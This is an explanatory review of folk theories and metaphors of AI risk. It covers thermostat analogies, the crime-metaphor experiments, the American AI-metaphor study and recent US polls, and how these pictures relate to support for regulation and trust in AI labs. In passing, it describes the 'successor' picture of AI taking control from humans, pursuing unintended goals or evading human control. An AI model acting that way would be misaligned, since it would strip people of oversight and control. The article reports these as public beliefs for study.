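# Folk theories of AI risk and public policy preferences

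## What a folk theory of AI risk is and how it is studied

A folk theory is an informal explanation, common among people without specialist training, of how something works and what could go wrong with it. People base their folk theories of artificial intelligence (AI) risk on films, news stories, a chatbot they use at work, or existing opinions about technology companies. Few members of the public have studied AI, but pollsters often ask them about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, found general support for regulation in North America and Europe. But someone who fears that AI will kill people and someone who fears that companies will use it to spy on them may both tell a pollster they support regulation and want quite different laws.

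### Thermostats and hackers

Home heating offers a simple example of folk theories. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents and found two explanations of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, which engineers accept, the thermostat senses the temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it steady. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat flow faster. The two theories lead to different habits. People who hold the valve theory turn the dial far up to warm a cold house quickly, while people who hold the feedback theory set the temperature they want and wait.

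One interviewee, Bill, said that turning up the dial was like stepping on a gas pedal. Bill's simplified picture of the furnace, which he used to predict what it would do, is a mental model. The gas pedal is an elicited metaphor, a comparison that a respondent makes in their own words and that researchers use as evidence of the respondent's mental model. Because many people share Bill's model (Kempton guessed that 25 to 50 percent of Americans use at least part of it), it is also a folk theory. A frame, by contrast, is a communicator's choice of which features to stress, and the audience may or may not adopt it. For example, a heating company might print a leaflet telling customers to think of the thermostat as an automatic switch.

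Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats but then laid out a complete theory, with operating rules, so asking people whether they understand a technology is a poor way to find out what they believe about it. He also sometimes left the dial alone because turning it up seemed sinful to him, so his theory alone did not determine what he did. When Kempton's questions pushed him towards a partial feedback theory, he adopted it for the moment, but seven months later he said he had forgotten it and probably gone back to his old ways. The experts' theory does not always serve people better. One woman's husband reasoned from the feedback theory that lowering the heat at night saves no fuel, a false conclusion that a valve theorist would never reach.

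Home computer security is closer to AI risk, because the danger is hidden and someone may intend it. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight folk models among home users, four of viruses and four of hackers. Users relied on these models to choose security software and to justify ignoring expert advice. The models don't adequately account for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack others, so many users take no precautions against them.

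### Five pictures of AI

Five pictures recur in talk about AI. Each implies a culprit, a route to harm and a remedy.

- AI as a tool: harm comes from a careless or malicious user, or from a faulty product. The remedy is sensible use and ordinary product rules.
- AI as a killer robot: a machine picks out people and injures or kills them. The remedy is a ban, or a rule that a human must decide.
- AI as a child: the system learns bad behaviour from the people and data that form it, and on some versions it can itself suffer. The remedy is a better upbringing, and perhaps some care for the AI.
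- AI as a successor: AI outgrows human beings and takes control from them, whatever its makers wanted. The remedy is to slow or stop its development, or to make sure of its goals first.
- AI as a weapon of companies: the firms that own AI use it to watch people, replace workers and gather power. The remedy is to restrain the firms.

The list organizes the evidence and does not sort people into types. One person can, in a single day, use a chatbot as a tool, worry about the company behind it, and find the successor picture plausible after watching a film.

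Three outcomes are relevant to policy. Support for regulation is agreement that the law should restrict AI, either in general or through a specific measure such as a ban or mandatory testing. Trust in labs is the belief that the companies developing the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or their leaders, will act in the public interest. Receptivity is how much a person changes their estimate of the risk or their view on policy after hearing a technical argument. One such argument is that training may produce a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.

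Trust in labs differs from trust in AI systems, which many surveys measure instead. A person may find a chatbot accurate enough to use every day and still think the company selling it would hide a danger to protect its profits. Another may believe the company means well but not want its product used for medical decisions. The two kinds of trust could lead to different policy views, since trusting a product is no reason to leave the company unsupervised. Dreksler and colleagues found only low to moderate trust in technology companies to govern themselves, and trust in governments was often not high either.

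### Methods, and how far to believe them

Open-ended questions let people answer in their own words, without suggesting answers to them. Researchers used such questions to collect some 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans. With this method, however, researchers have to sort the answers into categories that they devise themselves. To check the sorting, two people usually do it separately and see how often they agree.

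Interviews study fewer people in more depth, and the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies public communication, has used them to map thinking about AI. They can reveal that a theory exists and how its parts fit together, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Kempton's most detailed research on thermostats involved twelve people, of whom two gave the valve theory in full and at least three in part. The national estimate relied on two other small studies, one in Wales and one of college students in Massachusetts.

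Representative polls measure how many people hold each belief. Wash and Rader's *Too Much Knowledge?* did this for computer security by asking a large representative sample of American internet users about beliefs of the kind found in interviews. The best samples are probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Of the 112 studies in this field that Dreksler and colleagues examined, only 18 percent used one, and 43 percent recruited people online without quotas or weights to make the sample resemble the population.

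Researchers use regression to find which answers in a poll go together. It fits a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) that predicts one answer from others, and r², the variance explained, measures how good the predictions are. Suppose four people rate their worry about AI at 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their support for regulation at 2, 1, 4 and 3. Without knowing their worry, the best single guess for everyone's support is the average, 2.5, and the squared errors of that guess add up to 5. The best line is support = 1 + 0.6 × worry. It predicts 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4, and its squared errors add up to 3.2. So r² = 1 − 3.2/5 = 0.36, which means worry accounts for 36 percent of the variance in support and the other 64 percent comes from something else.

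In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts. The groups should then differ on average only in what they read, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in their answers to the text. The effect size d expresses that difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If one group averages 60 out of 100 on support for regulation, another averages 56, and the standard deviation is 20, then d = 4/20 = 0.2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The groups overlap heavily at 0.2. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 56 percent of the time at 0.2 and about 71 percent at 0.8, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

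Polls and regression cannot show that a picture of AI caused a policy view. If people who see AI as a weapon of companies favour strict rules, the picture may have led them to that view. But a long-standing dislike of big business could produce both, or people may want strict rules first and then adopt the picture that justifies them. A regression can adjust for dislike of business and other such factors only if the pollster asked about them. Experiments avoid these problems, but they test the effect of reading a frame for a minute or two, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to years of exposure to science fiction.

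### What a poll answer depends on

In May 2023, two polls of the British public on the effects of AI gave opposite results. YouGov asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's impact, and 19 percent were optimistic while 35 percent were pessimistic. The Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 to 10, and 41 percent gave a positive score while 27 percent gave a negative one. Dreksler and colleagues, who report both polls, knew of no study that had systematically compared the general questions about AI that surveys use.

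Selective reporting can distort a result just as badly. In another survey by the same statistics office, 43 percent of British adults said that AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28 percent said that it had more risks, and 14 percent said that it had more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would show twice as many pessimists as optimists but leave out the largest group.

Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, 42 percent could give a plausible definition, and a quarter thought the term simply meant robots. In 2018 only 28 percent of American adults recognised Netflix or Amazon recommendations as AI. Someone who pictures a robot when asking for AI to be regulated may not be asking for regulation of recommendation software. However, when Americans were asked in 2018 which applications used "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots",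 they gave much the same answers whichever term they saw, so they may not have clearly distinguished the two. These figures come from before chatbots were in wide use, and Dreksler and colleagues expected the association with robots to change as people met tools like ChatGPT. By August 2023 two thirds of British adults said they could at least partly explain what AI is, though Bill's case is a reason to be cautious about such self-reports.

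### Metaphors in policy

Policymakers also hold pictures of AI. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, argues that metaphors shape technology policy at five stages, beginning with invention. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologues rejected the comparison of man and machine, and Soviet science came to treat computers as tools to think with, while the United States later spent a billion dollars trying to build machines that think. Metaphors next affect which academic fields study a technology, and then which of its harms reach the political agenda. Campaigners against blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines made progress by emphasizing the injuries, but this approach helped the campaign against killer robots less. Metaphors also affect how officials draft rules. A regulator who classes AI as a product tends to use product safety law, which can miss risks that arise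 during development. Finally, metaphors shape policy in legislatures and courts. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the models collage tools, which implies copying. Critics of that comparison preferred to liken the models to an art inspector who measures every picture, which implies that training either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use.

Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI with the policy concerns that each one brings forward, and all five pictures resemble entries on that list. Maas links AI as "our creation" to parental duties and AI as a tool to reliability and engineering, and another entry covers AI as a tool of power concentration. The successor entry is linked to questions about long-run history and what humans might owe to whatever follows them, but the proposal to pause development appears under a separate entry on catastrophic risk. Evidently, both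 people who dread a successor and people who would welcome one can use the same picture.

Most of this evidence comes from historical cases and legal arguments, where it is hard to separate a metaphor's effect from the interests of whoever chose it. For example, the word "collage" did not convince the artists' lawyers that copying had occurred. Maas cites an experiment about crime as evidence that metaphors affect ordinary readers.

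### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and half that it was a virus infecting the city, with identical statistics. Enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, was proposed by 74 percent of the beast readers and 56 percent of the virus readers (d of roughly 0.45), who leaned more towards schools, jobs and root causes. Only 3 percent named the metaphor as an influence, while most pointed to the statistics. In an online version where the two texts differed by a single word, 71 percent of beast readers and 54 percent of virus readers proposed enforcement.

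In one variation, participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The gap vanished (64 to 65), so the words alone did not produce the effect. In another, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate further, and the metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that readers use a metaphor to organise the facts that come after it. They later found, in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), that the effect persisted when people picked from a list of measures.

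Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, questioned the design of the original studies, which had no neutral version. They also thought the later sentences of the one-word text, with their weakened "defense systems" and a city that "succumbed", could have reinforced either metaphor. So they added a text that called crime just a "problem", wrote versions without the supporting phrases, and in two of their four experiments asked for people's preferences before reading as well as after. They found no effect of the metaphor. People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they saw. By their own calculation, the first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect, so they enlarged the fourth.

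*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply to Steen and colleagues, showed that people had come to see one of the answer options, neighbourhood watch programmes, as closer to reform than to enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated the programmes at 59 in 2011 and 37 in 2014. Steen and colleagues had followed the older ratings and counted the programmes as enforcement. Recoding the option revealed the metaphor effect in the data from their fourth experiment after all.

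Recoding data after a failed replication leaves researchers room to find what they hoped for, so a fresh experiment in the same paper is better evidence. It dropped the disputed option and offered only police patrols or education reform. Among 521 people, 61.0 percent of those who read the beast metaphor chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor, a d of about 0.17. Patrols were chosen by 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats, a d of about 0.5. In 2011 the pair had reported that the metaphor's effect was larger than the gap between the parties, but four years later the party gap was nearly three times the size of the metaphor's effect.

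A German study was also inconclusive. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and found the effect among those who clearly favoured either reform or enforcement, using a lenient one-tailed test. About a quarter had proposed both equally, and when the analysis counted these people as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A metaphor probably does shift opinion on crime by a few percentage points, but detecting a shift that small takes hundreds of respondents. An experiment that describes AI as a "tool" to fifty people and as a "successor" to another fifty could easily miss an effect of that size.

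## Twelve thousand American metaphors for AI

The crime experiments gave people a metaphor and measured how it changed their answers. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked Americans to supply their own metaphor for AI, then asked whether they trusted AI and would be willing to use it. They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, and August 2024. They asked nothing about regulation or AI companies, so their data cannot tie a metaphor directly to a policy view. The data do provide a detailed inventory of what Americans compare AI to, and a test of how much can be inferred about people from the metaphors they choose.

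### The question and the people who answered

The researchers, from Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp, recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They removed 30 who gave an impossible age or finished in under three minutes. The rest answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers told them there were no wrong answers. To screen out answers written by chatbots, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, put the question to ChatGPT 100 times, and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. That left 11,790 metaphors. Most of the other missing answers are probably from July 2023, when technical problems stopped the collection, although the paper's demographic table includes 846 people for that month.

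Cheng and colleagues describe the sample as nationally representative in gender, ethnicity, education and age, but their own table makes this hard to accept for age and education. People aged 65 or over made up between 0.5 and 2.7 percent of each month's sample, compared with about a fifth of American adults. In September 2023 the sample included about four of them, too few for weighting to correct the imbalance. Roughly two thirds of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, nearly twice the national share.

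The question asks how AI works, so the answers are better evidence of how people picture the mechanism than of what they think could go wrong. Someone who fears that AI will take over the world could still answer "a very fast search engine".

### Twenty clusters

Sorting so many answers by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers had software do a first pass. A language model converted each metaphor into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar lists. A clustering program then put about 80 percent of the metaphors into 50 groups and left the rest out. The researchers merged the 50 groups into 20 by discussing them until they agreed. For example, they combined a group about stringing ideas together with one about a chef mixing ingredients into a group called "synthesizer". They then added a leftover metaphor to one of the 20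 groups if its embedding was close enough to the group's average. In the end, 10,629 metaphors, about 90 percent, belonged to a group.

Tools (such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife) and brains each made up 10 percent of answers, search engines 9 percent, assistants and robots 8 percent each, computers 7 percent, and libraries 5 percent. Children made up 4 percent, teachers 3 percent, gods 1 percent, and thieves 0.5 percent (57 people). AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025), an account of a workshop where Cheng presented the study, lists the thief among the predominant metaphors at about 10 percent, twenty times the paper's figure.

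Of the five pictures of AI, the tool and the child each have their own cluster. The robot cluster includes the Terminator, but also Wall-E, the well-meaning robot of the Pixar film, and Amazon's warehouse robots, so people who picture a killer robot make up an unknown fraction of the 8 percent.

Answers that fit the successor are spread over several clusters and have none of their own. The "folklore" cluster includes one respondent's comparison of AI to the golem of Jewish legend, which will inevitably turn on its creator, and another's to the Antichrist, who begins as a friend and ends as an overlord. An answer comparing AI to a runaway train that nobody can stop is in "future shaper". One describing it as a threat to human existence second only to nuclear weapons is in "god", along with answers that praise AI for knowing everything.

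There is also no cluster for AI as a weapon of companies. One respondent expected AI to be used mostly to violate data security for companies "that already make too much money", and the software assigned this answer to "future shaper" as well. The thief cluster comes closest, but it mixes people who accuse AI of plagiarism with people who accuse it of taking jobs. A copyright law might address the complaint about plagiarism without addressing the one about jobs.

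These mixtures arise because embeddings group answers by what people compare AI to, so a benevolent god and a menacing one end up together. A folk theory of risk depends more on the "because" half of the sentence, where respondents explain what the god might do. The shares are therefore good evidence of which comparisons come easily to people, but weaker evidence of how many people hold each theory of what could go wrong.

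In *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students*, students who answered the same kind of question also likened generative AI to a friend and to a brain. One chose a psychologist, "because it analyzes what we tell it".

### Scoring human-likeness

Besides sorting the metaphors, Cheng and colleagues scored each one for anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human. They adapted a measure that Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, had devised for studying how scientists and journalists write about technology. It exploits a convenient fact about English, which uses "he" or "she" for a person and "it" for a thing. For the metaphor "AI is a teacher" the procedure goes like this:

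1. Hide the word "AI", so that the sentence has a gap followed by "is a teacher".
2. Ask RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill gaps in text, how probable each word is as the missing one.
3. Add the probabilities of "he" and "she" to get P(human), and take the probability of "it" as P(non-human).
4. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio: A = ln(P(human) / P(non-human)).

Suppose RoBERTa gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.15 and "it" 0.05 (invented figures). Then P(human) is 0.45, the ratio is 0.45/0.05 = 9, and A = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. For "AI is a calculator" the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.60, so the ratio is 0.02/0.60 = 1/30 and A ≈ −3.4. A score of zero means that a human and a non-human pronoun are equally likely. Cheng and colleagues counted metaphors with a score above zero as human-like and all others as not, to report a simple percentage.

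The measure agrees reasonably well with human judgement. In the 2024 study, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not without seeing the scores. They agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the sentences they labelled anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. But those sentences came from research abstracts and news headlines, which are very different from one-line survey answers.

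The score also shows only whether people compare AI to a person, not whether they think AI has goals of its own, which is the belief that anyone making a technical argument about misalignment has to deal with. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it explains things well. Someone who writes that AI is a machine that wants to be rid of us gives it a motive, but the score would probably be negative because "it" fits that sentence better than "he".

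### Scoring warmth and competence

Psychologists have found that people size each other up mainly on two dimensions: warmth, meaning friendliness and good intentions, and competence, meaning the ability to carry those intentions out. To place metaphors on these dimensions, Cheng and colleagues used lists of 6,180 words that earlier research had tied to high or low warmth and competence. They averaged the embeddings of the warm words and subtracted the average of the cold ones:

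warmth axis = average(warm words) − average(cold words)

The result is an axis in the space of meanings that runs from cold to warm. A metaphor's warmth is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that axis, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have 768 dimensions, but this example uses two. If the warm words average (3, 1) and the cold words (1, 1), the axis is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). A metaphor at (3, 4) then has a warmth of (3×2 + 4×0) / (5×2) = 0.6, because its embedding has length 5 and the axis has length 2. They calculated competence the same way from the other lists.

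The great majority of metaphors scored above zero on both warmth and competence. "Shoddy thief" scored below zero on both, and so did an answer saying that AI is a computer predicting the next word without understanding, which is close to how some experts describe a chatbot. A detective who pieces clues together scored as competent but cold. One respondent's dog, gentle and loving but liable to bite without warning, scored as warm, although the respondent was evidently making a point about danger. Such misreadings probably have little effect on averages over thousands of answers, but they may make the score of any single answer unreliable.

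Human-like metaphors tended to be slightly warmer. The correlation between human-likeness and warmth was 0.45 across the 20 clusters and only 0.17 across individual answers. Exceptions include the thief, which is human but cold, and the library, which is not human but scored well on both warmth and competence.

### Changes from May 2023 to August 2024

Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth rose by 41 percent, while average competence fell by 8 percent. These are relative changes, and their direction is more notable than their size. A 34 percent rise would take a share of 20 percent to about 27 percent, and the monthly shares were roughly in that range. Average warmth stayed close to 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its 41 percent increase amounts to about 0.03.

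The metaphors shifted in the same direction. Month by month, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend, a robot, a god, an assistant or a child, and less likely to compare it to a computer, a synthesizer, a mirror or a search engine. With 20 clusters and the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant trend on average, and Cheng and colleagues found ten. They relate the shift to the arrival of products such as GPT-4 and Gemini and the spread of AI assistants. This seems plausible, since a chatbot that holds a conversation invites comparison with a person more readily than a search box does.

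The sample also changed, because each month's respondents were different people. The proportion who were white fell from 74 percent in May 2023 to 56 percent in February 2024 before recovering to 63 percent in August. The proportion who were women rose from 49 percent to 60 percent in January 2024 and then fell back to 52 percent. Women and non-white respondents gave more human-like metaphors than men and white respondents did. Some of the rise in human-likeness could therefore come from changes in who answered rather than changes in people's views. Calculating trends separately for each group would show how much.

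Researchers' language changed in the same way at about the same time. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) applied the same yes-or-no test to the abstracts of scientific papers and found human-like descriptions of technology in 34 percent of abstracts in January 2023 and 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the share rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. Some of the change in the public's language may therefore have come from experts. The 2024 AnthroScore study had found that news headlines about research are more anthropomorphic than the abstracts of the papers they report on.

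### What the metaphors predict

Cheng and colleagues measured trust by asking people how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. They measured willingness to adopt AI by asking people, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether they would rely on its information, depend on its decisions, share information about themselves with it, let it use their data, and tell it their feelings. All eight questions are about AI systems, not the labs.

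The researchers then ran a three-step regression and measured how much the variance explained (r²) increased at each step. The first step included only gender, race, age, survey month and how often the person used AI tools. The second added the 20 metaphor clusters, and the third added the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence.

| Predictors in the model | r² for trust in AI | r² for willingness to adopt AI |
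|---|---|---|
| Demographics, month and AI use | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus metaphor clusters | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| The same, plus perception scores | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that a model with metaphors and perceptions explains 75 percent more of the variance in trust than demographics and use alone. The figure is correct but makes the improvement sound larger than it is, because the variance explained rises only from 12 to 21 percent. Knowing which of 20 clusters a person's metaphor belongs to adds three percentage points, and the three perception scores add six more. Three points may overstate the clusters' contribution, because stepwise regression credits earlier predictors with any variance they share with later ones, and the perception scores come from the same sentences as the clusters. The assistant, friend, teacher and library clusters all predicted higher trust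 before the perception scores were added, but none did once the model included warmth and competence.

A few metaphors still had some predictive power in the full model. The next table gives their coefficients, which are differences in points on the trust and adoption scales with the other predictors held constant. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Metaphor | Frequency over time | Trust in AI | Willingness to adopt AI |
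|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | no clear trend | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Robot | rising | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Child | rising | −0.17* | −0.06 |
| Search engine | falling | −0.10* | −0.15* |
| Brain | no clear trend | 0.15* | 0.23* |
| God | rising | 0.16* | 0.40* |
| Thief | no clear trend | −0.60* | −0.69* |

The appendix lists 19 of the 20 clusters and leaves out "animal", so each figure is probably a comparison with people who likened AI to an animal, such as a dog or a parrot. Calling AI a tool or a robot makes no detectable difference to trust or to willingness to use it. People who called it a child were no less willing to use it, but they trusted it slightly less than their other answers would predict (−0.17). The child cluster is among the warmer ones, and warmth goes with trust, so these people trusted AI less than people who used other, equally warm metaphors.

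People who used the god metaphor trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Most of the god answers quoted in the paper are about AI knowing everything, and only one is about danger, so it would often be wrong to read "godlike AI" in a survey answer as fear of a successor.

The thief metaphor has by far the largest coefficient but contributes almost nothing to r² because so few people chose it. A gap of 0.60 that affects 0.5 percent of the sample adds about 0.005 × 0.60², or 0.002, to the variance of a scale that runs from 1 to 5.

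How often a person used AI tools was the strongest single predictor, with a coefficient of 1.54 for trust between the lightest and the heaviest users. Warmth (1.26) and competence (1.23) were the next strongest. But, as with other polls, the data cannot show whether the metaphor or the trust came first. Respondents also wrote their metaphor before they answered the trust questions, so writing "thief" may have led some of them to give a lower score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

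Differences between groups also complicate any simple link between people's metaphors for AI and their attitudes toward it. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, although human-likeness predicted slightly higher trust in the sample as a whole. Non-white respondents compared AI to a god or a genie more often than white respondents did, and trusted it more. Older respondents trusted AI more than younger ones, which contradicts earlier surveys. This last result probably does not describe older Americans in general, because few people over 65 took part and all of them were comfortable enough online to do paid surveys.

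### What comes to mind in 2026

The metaphors were collected only up to August 2024, and Americans have had much more contact with AI since then. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, so older people are properly represented. Chatbots came first with 29 percent, followed by robots and science fiction with 8 percent, images and videos with 7 percent, and generative AI and language models with 6 percent. The answers about robots and science fiction included *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 4 percent gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a type, and 16 percent gave answers outside Pew's categories.

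Dreksler and colleagues had expected the association between AI and robots to change as people met tools like ChatGPT, and chatbots now outnumber robots by more than three to one in these answers. Pew had never asked the question before, so nobody knows how many people would have said "robots" in 2018. The robot share equals the one in the metaphor study, but this is probably a coincidence, because a first association is different from a metaphor. A person who first thinks of ChatGPT may still describe it as a tool, a child or a thief.

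People can also hold strong opinions that their first associations don't reveal. Only 1 percent of Pew Research Center's respondents thought first of technology companies. But when Pew asked the same people how much confidence they had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 59 percent said "not too much" or "none", and 8 percent said "a great deal" or "quite a bit". The question covers all American companies, not just AI labs, but it comes much closer to measuring trust in labs than anything in the metaphor study.

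Both figures were the same in August 2024. In the year and a half between the two surveys, the share of adults who used chatbots rose from 33 percent to 49 percent, even though the later question was if anything stricter, since it asked whether people use chatbots rather than whether they had ever tried one. In the metaphor study, people who used AI more also trusted it more. The growth in use may have increased trust in the chatbots, but confidence in the companies did not rise.

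## AI as a tool, judged by one's own use

Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has little reason to see it as anything but a tool. The tool was one of the most frequent metaphors Americans used for AI, and chatbots were the most common first association in Pew's survey. A tool has no aims, so the blame for any harm falls on its user or its maker, and the law already has remedies for both: rules about use, product standards, and liability for damage. Related polls make it doubtful that people who see AI this way therefore see little need for new laws, though nobody appears to have tested this directly by identifying them and asking about regulation.

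### People who call AI a tool

The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked people in a 2026 survey on AI companions whether they considered AI a friend, and invited them to explain. Many wrote that it was a tool. "Just another tool to me, like a search engine or a calculator," one answered. Another thought the tool could do good or harm, depending on what the user wanted from it and how well the user could define that. This answer states nearly the whole folk theory, in which the user is to blame for any harm. A third worried more that bad data would produce bad output.

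The question partly prompts this answer, because calling AI a tool is the easiest way to deny that it is a friend. The replies therefore don't show how common this view of AI is.

Some people who called AI a tool were still uneasy about it. One called it just a tool for now and wondered what the future would bring. Another thought it was a tool that "wants to be more", because it learns from human beings, who don't like being tools either. A third thanked Alexa out of good manners, refused its advice about wearing a jacket, and then called AI dangerous because it takes jobs and weakens people's ability to think.

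Others use the word "tool" to demand that AI remain one. In April 2026 YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Everyday usefulness came up in 63 percent of the interviews, corporate responsibility in 32 percent, long-term threats to humanity in 20 percent, and governance and regulation in 19 percent. One man wanted AI to remain a tool because "tools extend human capability without taking away human judgment". He has a reason to want a law that keeps AI a tool, whereas someone who believes AI can only ever be a tool may see no need for one. The interviewees had volunteered to chat with an AI, so they probably liked the technology more than most Americans do. They were also addressing company bosses, not legislators, which may be why so few mentioned regulation.

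### Benefits to oneself and to society

*What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a small study by the research firm Second Raven, suggests that opinions of AI depend heavily on whether people judge it by their own use. On 30 October 2025 the firm asked 500 US adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Half agreed and 20 percent disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had in mind when they answered. Only 36 percent had considered any effects on society, such as lost jobs, surveillance, misinformation, or gains that go mostly to large companies. The other 64 percent had thought only of effects on individuals, such as finding information or saving time.

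Among people who considered only individuals, 62 percent said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 10 percent said the reverse. Among those who considered society, 31 percent said the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and 39 percent said the reverse. The 31-point difference between the groups in how many saw more benefits is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the second group had only about 180 people, and its 8-point lean towards drawbacks is about 1.3 standard errors, so opinion among such people may be evenly split.

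Second Raven concluded that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. The design cannot show this, because the interviewer asked for reasons only after people had answered. Someone who already disliked AI may have cited unemployment to justify that view. A survey experiment could settle this by telling half the sample to think about themselves and the other half to think about the country.

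The firm used its result to explain why two polls from 2025 seemed to conflict. Ipsos found that 42 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41 percent thought the reverse, while Pew found 50 percent concerned about AI and only 10 percent excited. According to Second Raven, respondents decide for themselves what "AI" means, so polls with different wording pick up different mixtures of personal and social judgement. This is plausible, since "products and services" brings to mind the apps on one's own phone, while a question about concern does not. But the firm never put the Pew question to its sample, and its own result on the Ipsos question, 50 to 20, is far from the near tie Ipsos found.

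Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more adults expected AI to affect them negatively than positively, and the same was true of its effect on society. This suggests that thinking about oneself isn't enough to make people optimistic. Perhaps Second Raven's respondents were rating the products they have now, while Pew's were predicting what would come next.

### Daily users and regulation

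In most polls, the closest proxy for seeing AI as a tool is frequent use, but it is a poor one because some frequent users see a chatbot as a friend, and use rises with income and education. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that people who use AI daily or weekly view it far more favourably than others do, as do graduates, white-collar workers and households earning over $100,000. The groups with the most favourable views of AI also use it most.

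People who like AI do not always expect it to be good for the country. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans what effect AI would have on the United States. In its *AI W38 Topline*, 23 percent of heavy users expected a positive effect and 34 percent a negative one. Light users (15 and 47 percent) were about as pessimistic as people who never used AI (11 and 46 percent). This fits Second Raven's finding, since the question was about the country and even heavy users were more often pessimistic than optimistic. In Annenberg's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

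More Americans now use AI, but their confidence in it has not risen. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, reported that 72 percent had used a major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46 percent. Fifty-nine percent wanted strict regulation and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation. Forty-eight percent of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. In a University of Southern California survey, most daily users wanted more regulation.

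The view of AI as a tool may be a better guide to which rules people want. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI make the final decision on a job application, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for a medical procedure, though 34 percent would let it assist with hiring. About three quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to judge people, and fewer than 6 percent disagreed. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool would ask for rules like these, which govern how it is used.

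The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, came closest to testing support for the policy that seeing AI as a tool implies. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models and no regulation, with all responsibility left to users. Seventy-eight percent chose standards and 8 percent chose no regulation. The wording favored standards, because it described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, which few people would vote against. When the institute varied its questions about federal oversight, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Even the lowest figure is a majority, so it is hard to believe that most people who see AI as a tool want no rules, unless far fewer people see it that way than the metaphors suggest.

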